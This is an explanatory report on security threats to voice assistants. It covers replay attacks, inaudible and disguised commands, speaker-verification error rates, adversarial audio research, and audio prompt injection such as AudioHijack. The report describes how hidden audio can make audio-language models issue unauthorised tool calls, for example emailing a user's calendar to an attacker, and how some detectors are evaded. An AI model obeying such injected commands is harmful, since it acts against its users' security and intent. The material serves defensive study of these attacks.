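# Attacks on voice assistants beyond small perturbations: replay, unauthorised triggering and command authenticity

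## How a voice assistant hears, checks and carries out a command

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken requests or acts on them. It runs on phones, watches, cars and home loudspeakers with built-in microphones. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) dates the first assistant on a mobile phone to 2011, when Apple released Siri with the iPhone 4S. In 2026 the main assistants are Siri, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) counts the last two as market leaders in the home. Besides setting timers and playing music, assistants now book flights, draft emails and operate door locks.

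Much of the research on fooling machine-learning systems concerns small perturbations, which are changes to a normal input that make the system misread it. The changes are kept below a fixed size, usually so that people do not notice them. Attacks on voice assistants often don't need such changes. The device recognises the words correctly, but they may come from a replayed recording, a signal that people in the room cannot hear, a television, or a person with no authority to give the command. This section shows where such attacks can enter by following one command, "unlock the front door", through a house with a smart speaker in the kitchen and an electronic lock.

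### From the microphone to the lock

Sound moves a thin plate inside the microphone, which changes an electrical capacitance. A circuit turns this change into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage thousands of times a second and records each measurement as a number. Human speech lies below 10 kilohertz, according to Li and colleagues, and a digital copy needs at least two measurements for every cycle of the highest frequency, so about 20,000 measurements a second are enough. All later stages work only on these numbers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sok*, a survey of the security of voice-controlled systems, call this capture stage the physical layer. They place three more layers above it: a preprocessing layer that cleans the signal, a "kernel" that works out the words and sometimes the speaker, and a service layer that carries out the request.

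A wake word is a phrase, such as "Hey Siri", that makes a device start treating speech as a request. To detect it, a small model runs all the time and scores each stretch of sound for its likeness to the phrase. When the score passes a set level, the assistant starts to process what follows. Users can also start Apple's new Siri with a button or a swipe, or on the Vision Pro headset by looking at it and speaking (Apple, 2026). According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, users of Google's home speakers can adjust how sensitively the device responds to "Hey Google". They can also turn on a setting that keeps it listening for a few seconds after each answer, so that follow-up commands need no wake word.

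Speech recognition software then filters the signal, cuts it into short overlapping frames and computes a set of numbers that describes each frame's spectrum. In the traditional design, an acoustic model maps those numbers to the basic sounds of speech, and a statistical language model picks the most likely sequence of words, which lets the system choose between phrases that sound alike. Newer recognisers do both with a single neural network. If the assistant uses speaker verification, a separate model compares the voice in the same audio with an enrolled voice to decide whether they belong to the same person.

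To carry out a command such as "unlock the front door", the assistant interprets it as an operation (unlock) and an object (the front door of this house), then sends a matching instruction to the service that controls the lock. Today a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually does the interpreting, but on its own it only produces text. Amazon, describing how it rebuilt Alexa, says that language models do not inherently support APIs, the interfaces through which one program can trigger actions in another, and that its engineers had to build an architecture to connect the models to tens of thousands of services and devices. The connection is usually made through a tool call (or function call). The model writes a short structured message with the name of an operation and its details, and ordinary software executes it.

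The instruction that reaches the lock typically carries the credentials of the household's account and no trace of the voice. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Xu and colleagues assume in theirs that the assistant runs on a trusted platform and that its communications are encrypted. These assumptions rule out tampering with the instruction on its way to the lock and make the microphone the obvious place to attack.

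### Models that read a transcript and models that take in sound

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025) describes the older design, in which one model transcribes the audio, a language model composes a reply from the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud. Amazon, announcing a product meant to replace this pipeline, said that it loses tone, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and speaking style. Amazon was concerned with natural conversation, but the loss also matters for security. The transcript of "unlock the front door" is the same whether the speaker was the owner, a six-year-old or a loudspeaker outside the window. The language model receives only this transcript, so any check on the sound itself has to be made by another component.

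An audio-language model is a large language model that takes sound directly as input, without first converting it to a transcript. In the dominant design, described in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), an encoder turns the audio into a series of numerical representations, a projector maps these into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model generates text from them and any written instructions. Models for spoken dialogue add a part that produces speech. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in assistants of this kind, also describes a variant with no projector, in which the system converts sound into a sequence of discrete units from a fixed set and the model processes them much as it processes pieces of text.

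Such a model can also call tools. The specification of *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview*, an earlier Google model, lists audio among the inputs and function calling among the supported features. A spoken command can therefore unlock a door without one component passing a written version of the command to another.

It is unclear whether giving the model the sound itself makes the assistant safer. In principle, the model can use cues that a transcript lacks, such as a second voice or the flat sound of a cheap loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues cite SELMA, a single model that detects the wake word, judges whether speech is meant for the device and transcribes it. But a model may not use all the cues it receives, and the same survey reports tests in which audio-language models failed to distinguish between the people in a room. Attackers also gain more ways to steer the model, because it can respond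 to features of the sound that a transcript would leave out.

Among the assistants in use at the end of 2026, Gemini Live, Google's mode for free-flowing spoken conversation, is the clearest case of sound going directly into the language model. It already ran on a "native audio" model when Android Central's *Google's upgraded Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio model makes AI more conversational* appeared. On 2 December 2026 Google released a successor, Gemini 4 Live, which McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, lists as available in the Gemini app and in Search. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a directory entry that relays Google's model card, lists the model's inputs as audio, images, video and text. On home speakers, however, Gemini Live is a separate mode that needs a subscription and starts with the words "Hey Google, let's chat". Everyday home commands need neither, and Google's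 help page does not specify whether they reach the language model as sound or as a transcript.

Alexa+ uses components of Amazon's Nova Sonic, a model that combines speech recognition, language processing and speech output in one architecture, GeekWire reported when the model came out in April 2025. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes Alexa+ as routing each request to whichever specialised model suits it, so requests may take different paths. The new Siri reached users in the autumn, on newer devices only, according to *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026). In a technical overview of the models behind it, Apple calls the most powerful on-device model "natively multimodal" and credits it with better dictation and more expressive voices, but does not explain how a spoken request to Siri enters the system. Models that take in sound are therefore in everyday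 use, but the companies' descriptions do not show which route a command such as "unlock the front door" takes through a given speaker, so a defence that works on only one of the two designs may not protect that speaker.

### How speaker verification works, and how it errs

Speech recognition and speaker verification use the same sound in opposite ways. Li and colleagues point out that a recogniser evens out the differences between speakers, so that it treats the same words alike whoever says them, while a speaker model averages out the words and keeps what is distinctive about the speaker.

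Verification begins with enrolment. The owner says a few phrases, and a neural network reduces them to a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that two recordings of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and recordings of different people give vectors that point in different ones. The device stores the owner's vector, *e*. When a command arrives, the network computes a new vector, *t*, and the system scores how alike the two are, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

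*s* = (*e* · *t*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*t*‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system accepts the speaker if the score *s* is at or above a threshold. An assistant that only has to identify which family member is talking still needs a threshold, because without one it would assign every stranger to the family member they most resemble.

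Two kinds of error are possible. A false acceptance lets in somebody else, and a false rejection turns the owner away. Suppose that the owner says "unlock the front door" ten times and that ten other people say it once each, with these invented scores:

- Owner: 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49
- Others: 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.51, 0.46, 0.41, 0.37, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18

The owner's scores overlap with those of strangers. The owner may have had a cold when scoring 0.49, and the stranger who scored 0.72 may be the owner's sister. No threshold separates the two groups completely. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, and lowering it does the reverse.

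| Threshold | Others accepted | Owner rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.68 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The two rates are equal, at 20 per cent, when the threshold is 0.60. Researchers call this the equal error rate and use it to compare systems with a single number; lower is better. It does not determine where a manufacturer should set the threshold. For a playlist, 0.50 might be fine. For the front door, a household would want something like 0.75, but the lock would then reject its owner's commands half the time. Real systems separate voices far better than these made-up scores do, but lowering one error rate still raises the other.

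The rates also apply to each attempt. If the false acceptance rate is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts by strangers succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Attempts by one person are not independent, and the sister will be accepted repeatedly.

Not every request has to pass such a check. Everyone in the house can use Google's home assistant, which applies particular restrictions through Voice Match, Google's speaker verification. For example, the person who manages the household can limit spoken searches of the camera history to recognised voices or open them to guests and children.

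### What makes a command genuine

The "others" in the example were speaking in their own voices. If one of them had played a recording of the owner, the score would probably have landed in the owner's row, and no threshold would have helped. A household therefore needs more than a matching voice before the door opens. It needs command authenticity, which means that an authorised person spoke the command, just now and to this device, and that the words acted on are the words spoken. Any one of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold.

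1. The right speaker: the voice belongs to someone whom the household allows to give the device orders. A neighbour who shouts "unlock the front door" through the letterbox fails this one.
2. Spoken now: the person is saying the words at this moment. Last Tuesday's recording of the owner fails, although the voice and the words are the owner's. Playing it to the device is a replay attack.
3. Addressed to this device: the owner, on the phone to a partner at home, says "unlock the front door" because the plumber has arrived, and the speaker on the kitchen counter takes it as an order.
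4. Words intact: the owner says "lock the front door" and the system acts on "unlock".

The processing chain covers these conditions unevenly. Speaker verification addresses the first. The second requires liveness detection, which decides whether speech comes from a person present now or from a loudspeaker. The wake word is weak evidence for the third, because anyone can say it and any loudspeaker can play it. Amazon Science's *Alexa unveils new speech recognition, text-to-speech technologies* describes an Alexa feature that combines the camera image with the sound to determine whether a person is talking to the device or to someone else. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes a preview feature, Proactive Audio, with which the model answers only speech directed at the device. The fourth condition has no component of its own. An assistant can read the command back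 and wait for a "yes", but it then has to establish that the "yes" is genuine.

The report uses this four-part working definition because it sorts attacks by what goes wrong. It is not an agreed standard. Xu and colleagues, for example, sort attacks by the layer of the system each one targets. Wang and colleagues treat the source of speech and its intended addressee as separate questions, much as this report does, but they classify replayed recordings under impersonation and altered sound under sensing.

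Authority is permission for a given person to have a given action carried out in the present circumstances. If an eleven-year-old whose voice the family has enrolled clearly tells the device to unlock the front door at two in the morning, the command is authentic, but the parents may not want the door to open. Wang and colleagues also distinguish who is speaking from what that person may control, and they express authority as a policy that covers the speaker, the addressee, the requested operation and the context. A replayed recording of the owner is the reverse case, because the owner is allowed to open the door but did not give the command.

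## Whether small perturbations are the right model of the attacker

Most research on defending against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err, assumes that the attacker makes only small perturbations. If people who attack voice assistants work this way, a recogniser that withstands small changes gives the assistant some real protection. Otherwise, researchers have spent years defending against a kind of attack that is rare in practice.

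### The standard rule

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rule, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an input *x*, drawn at random from normal data, whose correct label is *y*. The attacker then picks the change

*δ*′ = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

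Here *L*, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. For digital sound, *x* is the list of measurements from the microphone, and *δ* is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of *δ*, often measured by its largest entry, and *ε* is the limit on that size. If *ε* is 1 per cent of the loudest measurement, the attacker may change every measurement in the recording by up to that amount. Researchers then report how often the model errs on the altered inputs, averaged over many starting points.

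This formula rewards any error, and an attacker who wants the door open needs a particular one. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, therefore turned the problem round. They chose a sentence *t* and searched for the quietest change that made the recogniser output exactly that sentence:

minimise dB(*δ*) − dB(*x*), such that *C*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

*C* is the transcript, and the difference in decibels compares the peak of the change with the peak of the recording. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, with full access to its parameters. They aimed for ten wrong sentences with each of 100 recordings, and every attempt worked. The average change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person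 talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, and make speech vanish from the transcript. In principle, then, a recording of "lock the front door" or of a violin sonata could come out as "unlock the front door".

Carlini and Wagner fed their altered recordings straight into the recogniser. When they played the recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, the attack stopped working, and they accepted that this limited the threat. Even faint random noise could undo the basic attack. Versions that survived such noise needed changes about 10 decibels louder, and versions that survived MP3 compression needed changes about 15 decibels louder. Carlini and Wagner expected later researchers to make such recordings work when played through the air, and pointed out that unintelligible and inaudible commands already did.

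### Five action spaces

An action space is the set of inputs an attacker may present to the system. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five, which differ in the attacker's starting point and in how a person must perceive the result. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the house with the electronic lock.

| Action space | What the attacker may present | "Unlock the front door" |
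|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | The owner's recorded "lock the front door" sounds exactly as before, but the assistant reads "unlock" |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that leave its content intact | The same recording now hisses and wavers. Anyone can still hear the owner say "lock", but the assistant reads "unlock" |
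| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would strike a person as genuine | An invented radio advertisement plays in the kitchen, and the assistant takes part of it for the command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | The sound must convey a request to open the door, in any voice or wording, and get past a filter that blocks such requests |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | The house is empty, and a burglar plays the owner's recorded voice through the letterbox |

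The two perturbation cases are the only ones in which the attacker works from a starting point that somebody else supplies. Limits from the attacker's equipment or from working in a physical room are separate in this scheme and can apply to any row.

A guarantee for a small action space gives little assurance about a larger one. If set *B* contains every input in set *A*, the worst error in *B* is at least as bad as the worst error in *A*, and it may be far worse. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They took the best available defence against small perturbations and altered only the background of each image, as strongly as they liked, leaving the digit clearly visible. The defended model failed on all of them. In a cruder test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. Half the time they found an error within six tries, without using any knowledge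 of the model's parameters or training data.

### The argument against the rule

Gilmer and colleagues start from the premise that a threat model should describe someone with a goal and a real system to attack, who will use whatever method works with the least effort. A popular example in the research is a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making one takes expertise, and the sign may not fool the car that comes along. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and doesn't depend on which car comes along.

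Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real attackers who face the limits in the formula. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Somebody with a stolen phone can hold any mask or picture up to its camera. None of these attackers receives a random input and has to return it looking untouched. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case that required indistinguishability. They accepted that a less noticeable attack can have advantages, such as deniability or going undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who fails with an undetectable change can try a bigger one or start from a different input.

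In one of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, an attacker wants a home voice assistant to unlock a security system or buy something, and hides the command in audio that seems innocuous, such as a voicemail or a television advertisement. They say the example assumes that someone whose suspicions the attacker must not arouse is present and listening, and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. Either assumption might not hold in practice. If nobody is listening, the attacker can simply say "unlock the front door". If the device answers "unlocking the front door", anyone listening will hear what it is doing even if the command was hidden. They argue that an attacker who can accept this would hardly worry about the command sounding odd.

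That last step can be challenged. The spoken answer tells the household that the door has opened, but not who opened it, and by then the burglar may be inside. A burst of strange noise from the radio beforehand points to the culprit and may give someone time to intervene. An attacker could therefore worry about people noticing the noise but not about them hearing the answer. Gilmer and colleagues hedge the point and call all their scenarios sketches. Even so, the objection shows only that the attacker wants a sound that arouses no suspicion. The sound needn't be indistinguishable from an original, because the people in the kitchen have no original to compare it with.

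Their next premise is that *ε* is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but is hard to see. Similarly, delaying a recording by a thousandth of a second changes nearly every measurement in it, but nobody could hear the difference. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a survey of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR) and speaker identification, point out that audio can also be jarring to the ear while its numerical distance from the original stays small. So the formula sets the wrong limit even for an attacker who needs to go unnoticed.

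Finally, models make mistakes even on unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker presents normal inputs until the model gets one wrong. The owner's sister did this with her own voice when speaker verification mistook her for the owner. Many defences against small perturbations make the model less accurate on normal inputs, which makes this attack easier.

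Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, added a partial dissent. He argues that in most cases the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and transfer it to other models. Errors from small perturbations can be very predictable, so they may be worth fixing even if they are a tiny fraction of all possible errors. He also defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may help security later. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small perturbations as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and as a problem still largely unsolved after a decade. This seems the fairest reading for voice assistants too. A recogniser that outputs "unlock" when people hear "lock" has a defect, whoever exploits it, but fixing that defect is not enough to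 secure the door.

### Commands that the assistant reads correctly

When a burglar replays the owner's "unlock the front door", the recogniser produces the correct transcript, so *L* in the formula is close to zero. The same is usually true of an inaudible command, because the microphone turns it into a signal much like ordinary speech. A defence that only removes recognition errors doesn't help in these cases.

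It could even help the burglar. Perfect robustness to small perturbations would mean that

*C*(*x* + *δ*) = *C*(*x*), for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

If *x* is the owner's recorded command and *δ* is the slight distortion from a cheap loudspeaker, this guarantees that the assistant will still understand the replay.

Gilmer and colleagues define success for the attacker as causing a labelling error, and warn that if the attacker has an easier route that doesn't require one, their kind of game may miss something important about the system. Abdullah and colleagues leave replay attacks out of their survey because, they say, these don't exploit any specific part of the processing chain. That is a reasonable boundary for a survey of recognition errors, but a household cares whether an attacker can get the door open, even if the assistant recognises the command correctly.

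Robustness to small perturbations bears most directly on the last of the four conditions for command authenticity, that the words acted on are the words spoken. It can also support the other three if a model checks them. For example, an attacker might make a small change to a recording that causes a liveness detector to label it as live speech. The same applies to speaker verification. A more robust liveness detector would make the replay harder, but only in an assistant that has such a detector.

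### AudioHijack, where the user hears the altered sound

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest candidate for the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. Its method, AudioHijack, targets assistants that take in audio from outside. A third party alters a piece of audio, and a user later asks the assistant to do something with it, such as transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker can neither see nor change the user's request and must not alert the user, who is present, but does know the architecture and parameters of the audio-language model.

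A neighbour could send the owner a voice message about the bins that contains a hidden command to open the front door. If the owner then asks an assistant with access to the lock to summarise the message, the assistant could open the door. In this case somebody is listening, so the audio has to sound like a normal message.

Chen and colleagues begin with a relative of the standard rule:

minimise *L*(*M*(*x̂*, *c*), *r*), such that ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ < *ε*

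*M* is the model, *x̂* the altered audio, *c* the user's unknown request and *r* a response the attacker chose in advance. The attack makes the model begin its output with *r*. If *r* is a tool call, ordinary software may execute it as though the user had asked for it.

Chen and colleagues faced three difficulties. Some models convert sound into discrete units, and this step blocks the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each number. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation during the search. Because the request was unknown, they optimised the audio against 100 sample requests at once and favoured changes that drew the model's attention away from the request and towards the audio. To keep the audio sounding natural, they made the change resemble a room's echo, whereas earlier methods had added faint noise.

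The choice of echo matters for the argument about imperceptibility because the final method keeps the altered audio close to an echoing version of the original, and its sound-quality scores use that version as their reference. A listener who had both the original and the altered audio could probably tell them apart, but one who had only the altered audio would hear a recording made in a slightly more echoey room. Despite the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title, this fits the content-preserving or non-suspicious action space better than the indistinguishable one. Chen and colleagues also judged the sound with automatic measures, not a panel of listeners.

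They attacked 13 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they tried to make each model give one of ten unwanted responses, such as refusing a harmless request or passing on a phishing link. They tested each response on 100 requests not used to prepare the attack, for a total of 13,000 trials. They also tested tool use on three models, trying to make them run a web search, download a file, or look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. None of the tools controlled a lock. Average success rates across all these kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79 to 96 per cent.

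SpeechGPT was the exception among the 13, with rates of only 15 to 42 per cent. It represents sound with a vocabulary of 1,000 units, which Chen and colleagues think left them too little room for fine adjustments. Voxtral-Mini carried out the calendar theft in only 59 per cent of trials because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. When they altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the attack on the smallest model worked 97 per cent of the time, but in a ten-minute clip the rate fell to 58 per cent. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89 per cent.

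Chen and colleagues then took altered audio prepared on openly available models and sent it to three related commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral through the companies' programming interfaces. The attack triggered unauthorised tool use in 58 per cent of attempts on Microsoft's agent and in 65 and 41 per cent on Mistral's two. The lowest rate came from an agent that shares its audio component with the model used for preparation but has a different language model. These rates need some care because the researchers picked 50 samples per type of misbehaviour that had already worked on their own machines, and used the same tool definitions as in their local tests. They did not test phones, smart speakers or complete assistant platforms, and they say that the attack transfers poorly between families of models.

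Simple defences did little. Warning the model about injected instructions and giving it examples lowered most attack success rates by less than 7 percentage points. Asking the model to check its own response against the user's request caught 28 per cent of the attacks, with 4 per cent false alarms. WaveGuard, a detector that distorts the audio and looks for a large change in the model's output, did only slightly better than chance. The best detector examined the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gave to the audio and to the request. It found 93 per cent of the altered files, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. But when the attacker knew about the detector and steered the model's attention less strongly, it found only 69 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

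AudioHijack helps restore the case for imperceptibility. It meets the first of Gilmer and colleagues' assumptions, since a user is present and may notice something odd. It can also meet the second, because the attack worked best when the target was a structured tool call, which an assistant has no need to read aloud. It is now plausible that an attacker could gain a lot from a change that people overlook, so robustness to such changes would be worth having in any assistant that processes other people's audio.

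The neighbour in this example does not need to make *indistinguishable* changes, because the user never receives the original message and the neighbour can record whatever message suits the attack. Chen and colleagues also describe situations with no listener, such as software agents that automatically fetch audio from web pages and chat messages. Such an agent would process even a plainly spoken command.

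There is also evidence that attackers do not need to keep their changes small. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a bystander who has no knowledge of the assistant's internals and plays sound while the user is talking to it. They set no numerical limit on the change. Some of their sounds are inaudible, some resemble background noise, and others are audible speech in a foreign language or at an unusual speed. They made the injected sound stronger where a listener would be unlikely to understand it. The average attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, was 69.1 per cent. The tests ran in a simulated environment that recorded which tools the model tried to use, and Liu and colleagues caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions. Still, their attacker needs less knowledge than AudioHijack's and has a much larger action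 space.

### What the attacker knows and how the sound arrives

Two further parts of the threat model determine whether any of these attacks could open a real door. Abdullah and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know about five parts of a system: its task, signal cleaning, feature extraction, the model, and the step that turns the model's output into text.

- A white-box attacker knows all five. This is the position of anyone who attacks an open model.
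- A grey-box attacker knows some of them, perhaps from a company's technical documentation.
- A black-box attacker knows only the task, for example that the system transcribes English. Commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa put most attackers in this position.
- A no-box attacker knows nothing. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of someone whose phone calls pass through an unknown surveillance system.

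Their scheme separates how many times the attacker can query the system from whether the system returns only its answer or also its confidence.

The second part is the channel. A digital file can reach the model without losing anything. A telephone network compresses the sound, drops parts of it and adds static. Over the air, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound, and other noises mix in. Abdullah and colleagues put lossy file formats such as MP3 in a separate category, where an attack is harder than with a direct file but easier than over a phone line or the air. In the house with the electronic lock, a voice message that the owner passes to the assistant travels as a file. A call on speakerphone travels through the telephone network and then through the air in the kitchen. Sound from a loudspeaker outside the window travels only through the air.

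Of the 18 attacks that Abdullah and colleagues tabulate, twelve produce audio that sounds clean to people, and only three of those worked through the air. The other six use inaudible or noise-like sound. Five of these worked through the air, all without inside knowledge of the target. Attackers who gave up on clean-sounding audio thus tended to have more success through the air and to need less knowledge of the target, at least against the systems of the time.

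Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether attacks built on one model work on another. Attacks that follow a model's gradients, such as Carlini and Wagner's, almost never did. Even when they trained the same recogniser twice with identical data, settings and random starting values, attacks built on one copy failed on the other. They attributed this to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training. They allowed for an exception when one model is a fine-tuned version of another, which may explain why AudioHijack worked on the commercial agents. Microsoft and Mistral had published models closely related to the ones they were selling, so the attacker could prepare on a model very similar to the target.

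Small perturbations have a poor record against finished products. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried published attacks on commercial transcription services and then played them aloud to five assistants. One attack, Devil's Whisper, hides commands in music. When the researchers uploaded the files, it succeeded with 10 samples out of 10 on both Google's and Microsoft's services. When they played the audio through a loudspeaker, it succeeded with 0 out of 10 on Siri, Google Home, Amazon Echo, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. To find out whether the music was drowning out the commands, the team mixed plain spoken commands into it at the same power, and the recognisers understood all of them. The devices were apparently losing the perturbation, perhaps when they cleaned up the signal.

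SMACK, which alters the rhythm and intonation of a sentence without adding noise, was the only method in this group that worked over the air. It scored 4 out of 10 on Google Home, 3 on Siri and 1 on Cortana. People can hear the result clearly, and it has to resemble the sentence the attacker wants the device to recognise. Unintelligible commands scored at most 3 out of 10 on any device. Each test used only ten samples, and the assistants have changed a good deal since 2023, but the gap between uploaded files and sound from a loudspeaker is too wide to put down to chance.

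That gap is less reassuring for newer assistants, because people now give them audio files. The attacker in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) sends altered speech or music through a streaming service, a messaging app or an internet call. The audio has to survive compression, but it never passes through a loudspeaker, the air or a microphone. This attacker, like AudioHijack's, has white-box access to the model. The difficulty of attacking over the air still helps protect a smart speaker that only listens to sound in the room. If the same assistant also summarises voice messages, an attacker could avoid that difficulty by sending the altered audio as a message.

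### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues complained that defences addressed an unrealistic threat, and later critics have extended the complaint to attacks. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers accept attacks with generous assumptions, such as full access to the model or unlimited attempts, and then expect a defence to withstand every such attack using the model alone. In practice, a model is part of a larger system that can log requests, limit their number and block suspicious users.

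Eykholt and colleagues illustrated this with image classifiers. An attacker usually has to send many nearly identical inputs before finding one that works, and a simple monitor can detect the similarity. With a monitor that stored the last 50 queries, they stopped 93 of 100 white-box attacks and 87 of 100 black-box attacks on a model already trained to resist perturbations. An attacker could evade the monitor by sending enough harmless queries in between, but this took longer, and the attacker had to guess how many queries the monitor stored. They also cite a study of real phishing pages, whose makers evaded detection by blurring, cropping and misspelling and used none of the published attack methods.

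Past experience is also a good reason to assume a capable attacker who knows the defence. Gilmer and colleagues themselves count 18 proposed defences that turned out weaker than first reported once other researchers attacked them properly. A household would be unwise to rely on nobody ever learning how its assistant works.

AudioHijack shows a limit of monitoring, because the attacker does all the searching on a private copy of a published model and the company that runs the assistant sees only the finished file. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary once an attacker has such an input. Their argument applies better to closed systems like Siri, where an attacker would have to experiment on the device itself, and where Wang, Yan and colleagues found that most attacks failed.

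However, dropping the limit on perturbation size takes away a measure that researchers shared, as Rando and colleagues point out. The limit suited image classifiers because the right answer depended on the input, so a slightly altered picture of a cat should still count as a cat. With large language models, the aim is usually to prevent certain outcomes whatever the input, so researchers let the attacker enter anything. Rando and colleagues warn that this makes the problems harder to define and makes it hard to tell whether a new defence is an improvement.

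Opening the front door without authority is equally bad whether the sound differed from normal speech slightly, greatly or not at all. Researchers testing a voice assistant can still set limits on the attack, but they have to take them from the situation: where a loudspeaker could stand, who is within earshot, whether the attacker has a recording of the owner, and how many attempts the device allows. Such limits are harder to compare between laboratories than a single value of *ε*, but a manufacturer can check them against conditions in a real kitchen.

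## What it means for an owner to be unaware of a command

Researchers often call a voice command "hidden" when the device's owner does not realise that somebody has given it. The word covers four situations. The owner may be unable to hear the sound, may hear it without understanding it, may mistake it for something harmless, or may be absent. Each situation requires something different from the attacker, and an experiment on one gives little evidence about the others.

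### Four ways to miss a command

In the house with the electronic lock, the four situations look like this.

| The owner | What the attacker needs | What could expose the command |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot hear the sound | A signal outside the range of human hearing that the microphone turns into speech | The assistant's light, tone or spoken reply, or the noise of the lock |
| Hears it but cannot understand it | A sound too distorted for people to follow, though the recogniser still finds the words in it | The same clues, and the strange noise itself |
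| Takes it for something harmless | A disguise that suits the room and the listener, such as a song or a foreign language | The same clues, and anyone who knows the song or speaks the language |
| Is not there | A plainly spoken command that reaches the microphone, and some confidence that nobody is home | A neighbour, a camera, the assistant's log, or an unlocked door when the owner returns |

A device can also warn its owner with signals simpler than the assistant's spoken reply, such as beeps, vibrations and flashing lights. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) concluded that these help only if the owner is present and can still do something useful, such as undoing the action. They also expected most people to get used to the signals and stop noticing them. They modelled an attacker trying to silence a beep by playing an opposing sound wave, and found this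 nearly impossible even under assumptions that made it far easier than in real life.

In an empty house nobody hears the warning, so the attacker does not need to disguise the command. Any recorded or synthetic voice works if the assistant does not check who is speaking, and a malicious app can even make a phone play a command to itself. In the other three situations somebody is within earshot, so a claim about them needs evidence from human listeners as well as from machines.

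### Noise that a recogniser could read

The numbers a recogniser computes for each frame of audio leave out much of the sound, so many different sounds produce nearly the same numbers. Some of the discarded information helps people understand speech. An attacker can therefore make a command unintelligible to people by damaging that information, while leaving the recogniser's numbers almost unchanged.

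Carlini and colleagues first did this without inside knowledge of the recogniser. They converted a spoken command into such numbers, turned the numbers back into sound, and adjusted the process until the phone still understood the result but they could not. They played three commands to an Android phone and an iPhone in a conference room, with background noise from places such as a shopping mall. Both phones used Google's recogniser of the time. Paid online workers then transcribed the recordings, and no worker heard both the original and the altered version of the same command.

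| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, distorted version | People, normal version | People, distorted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

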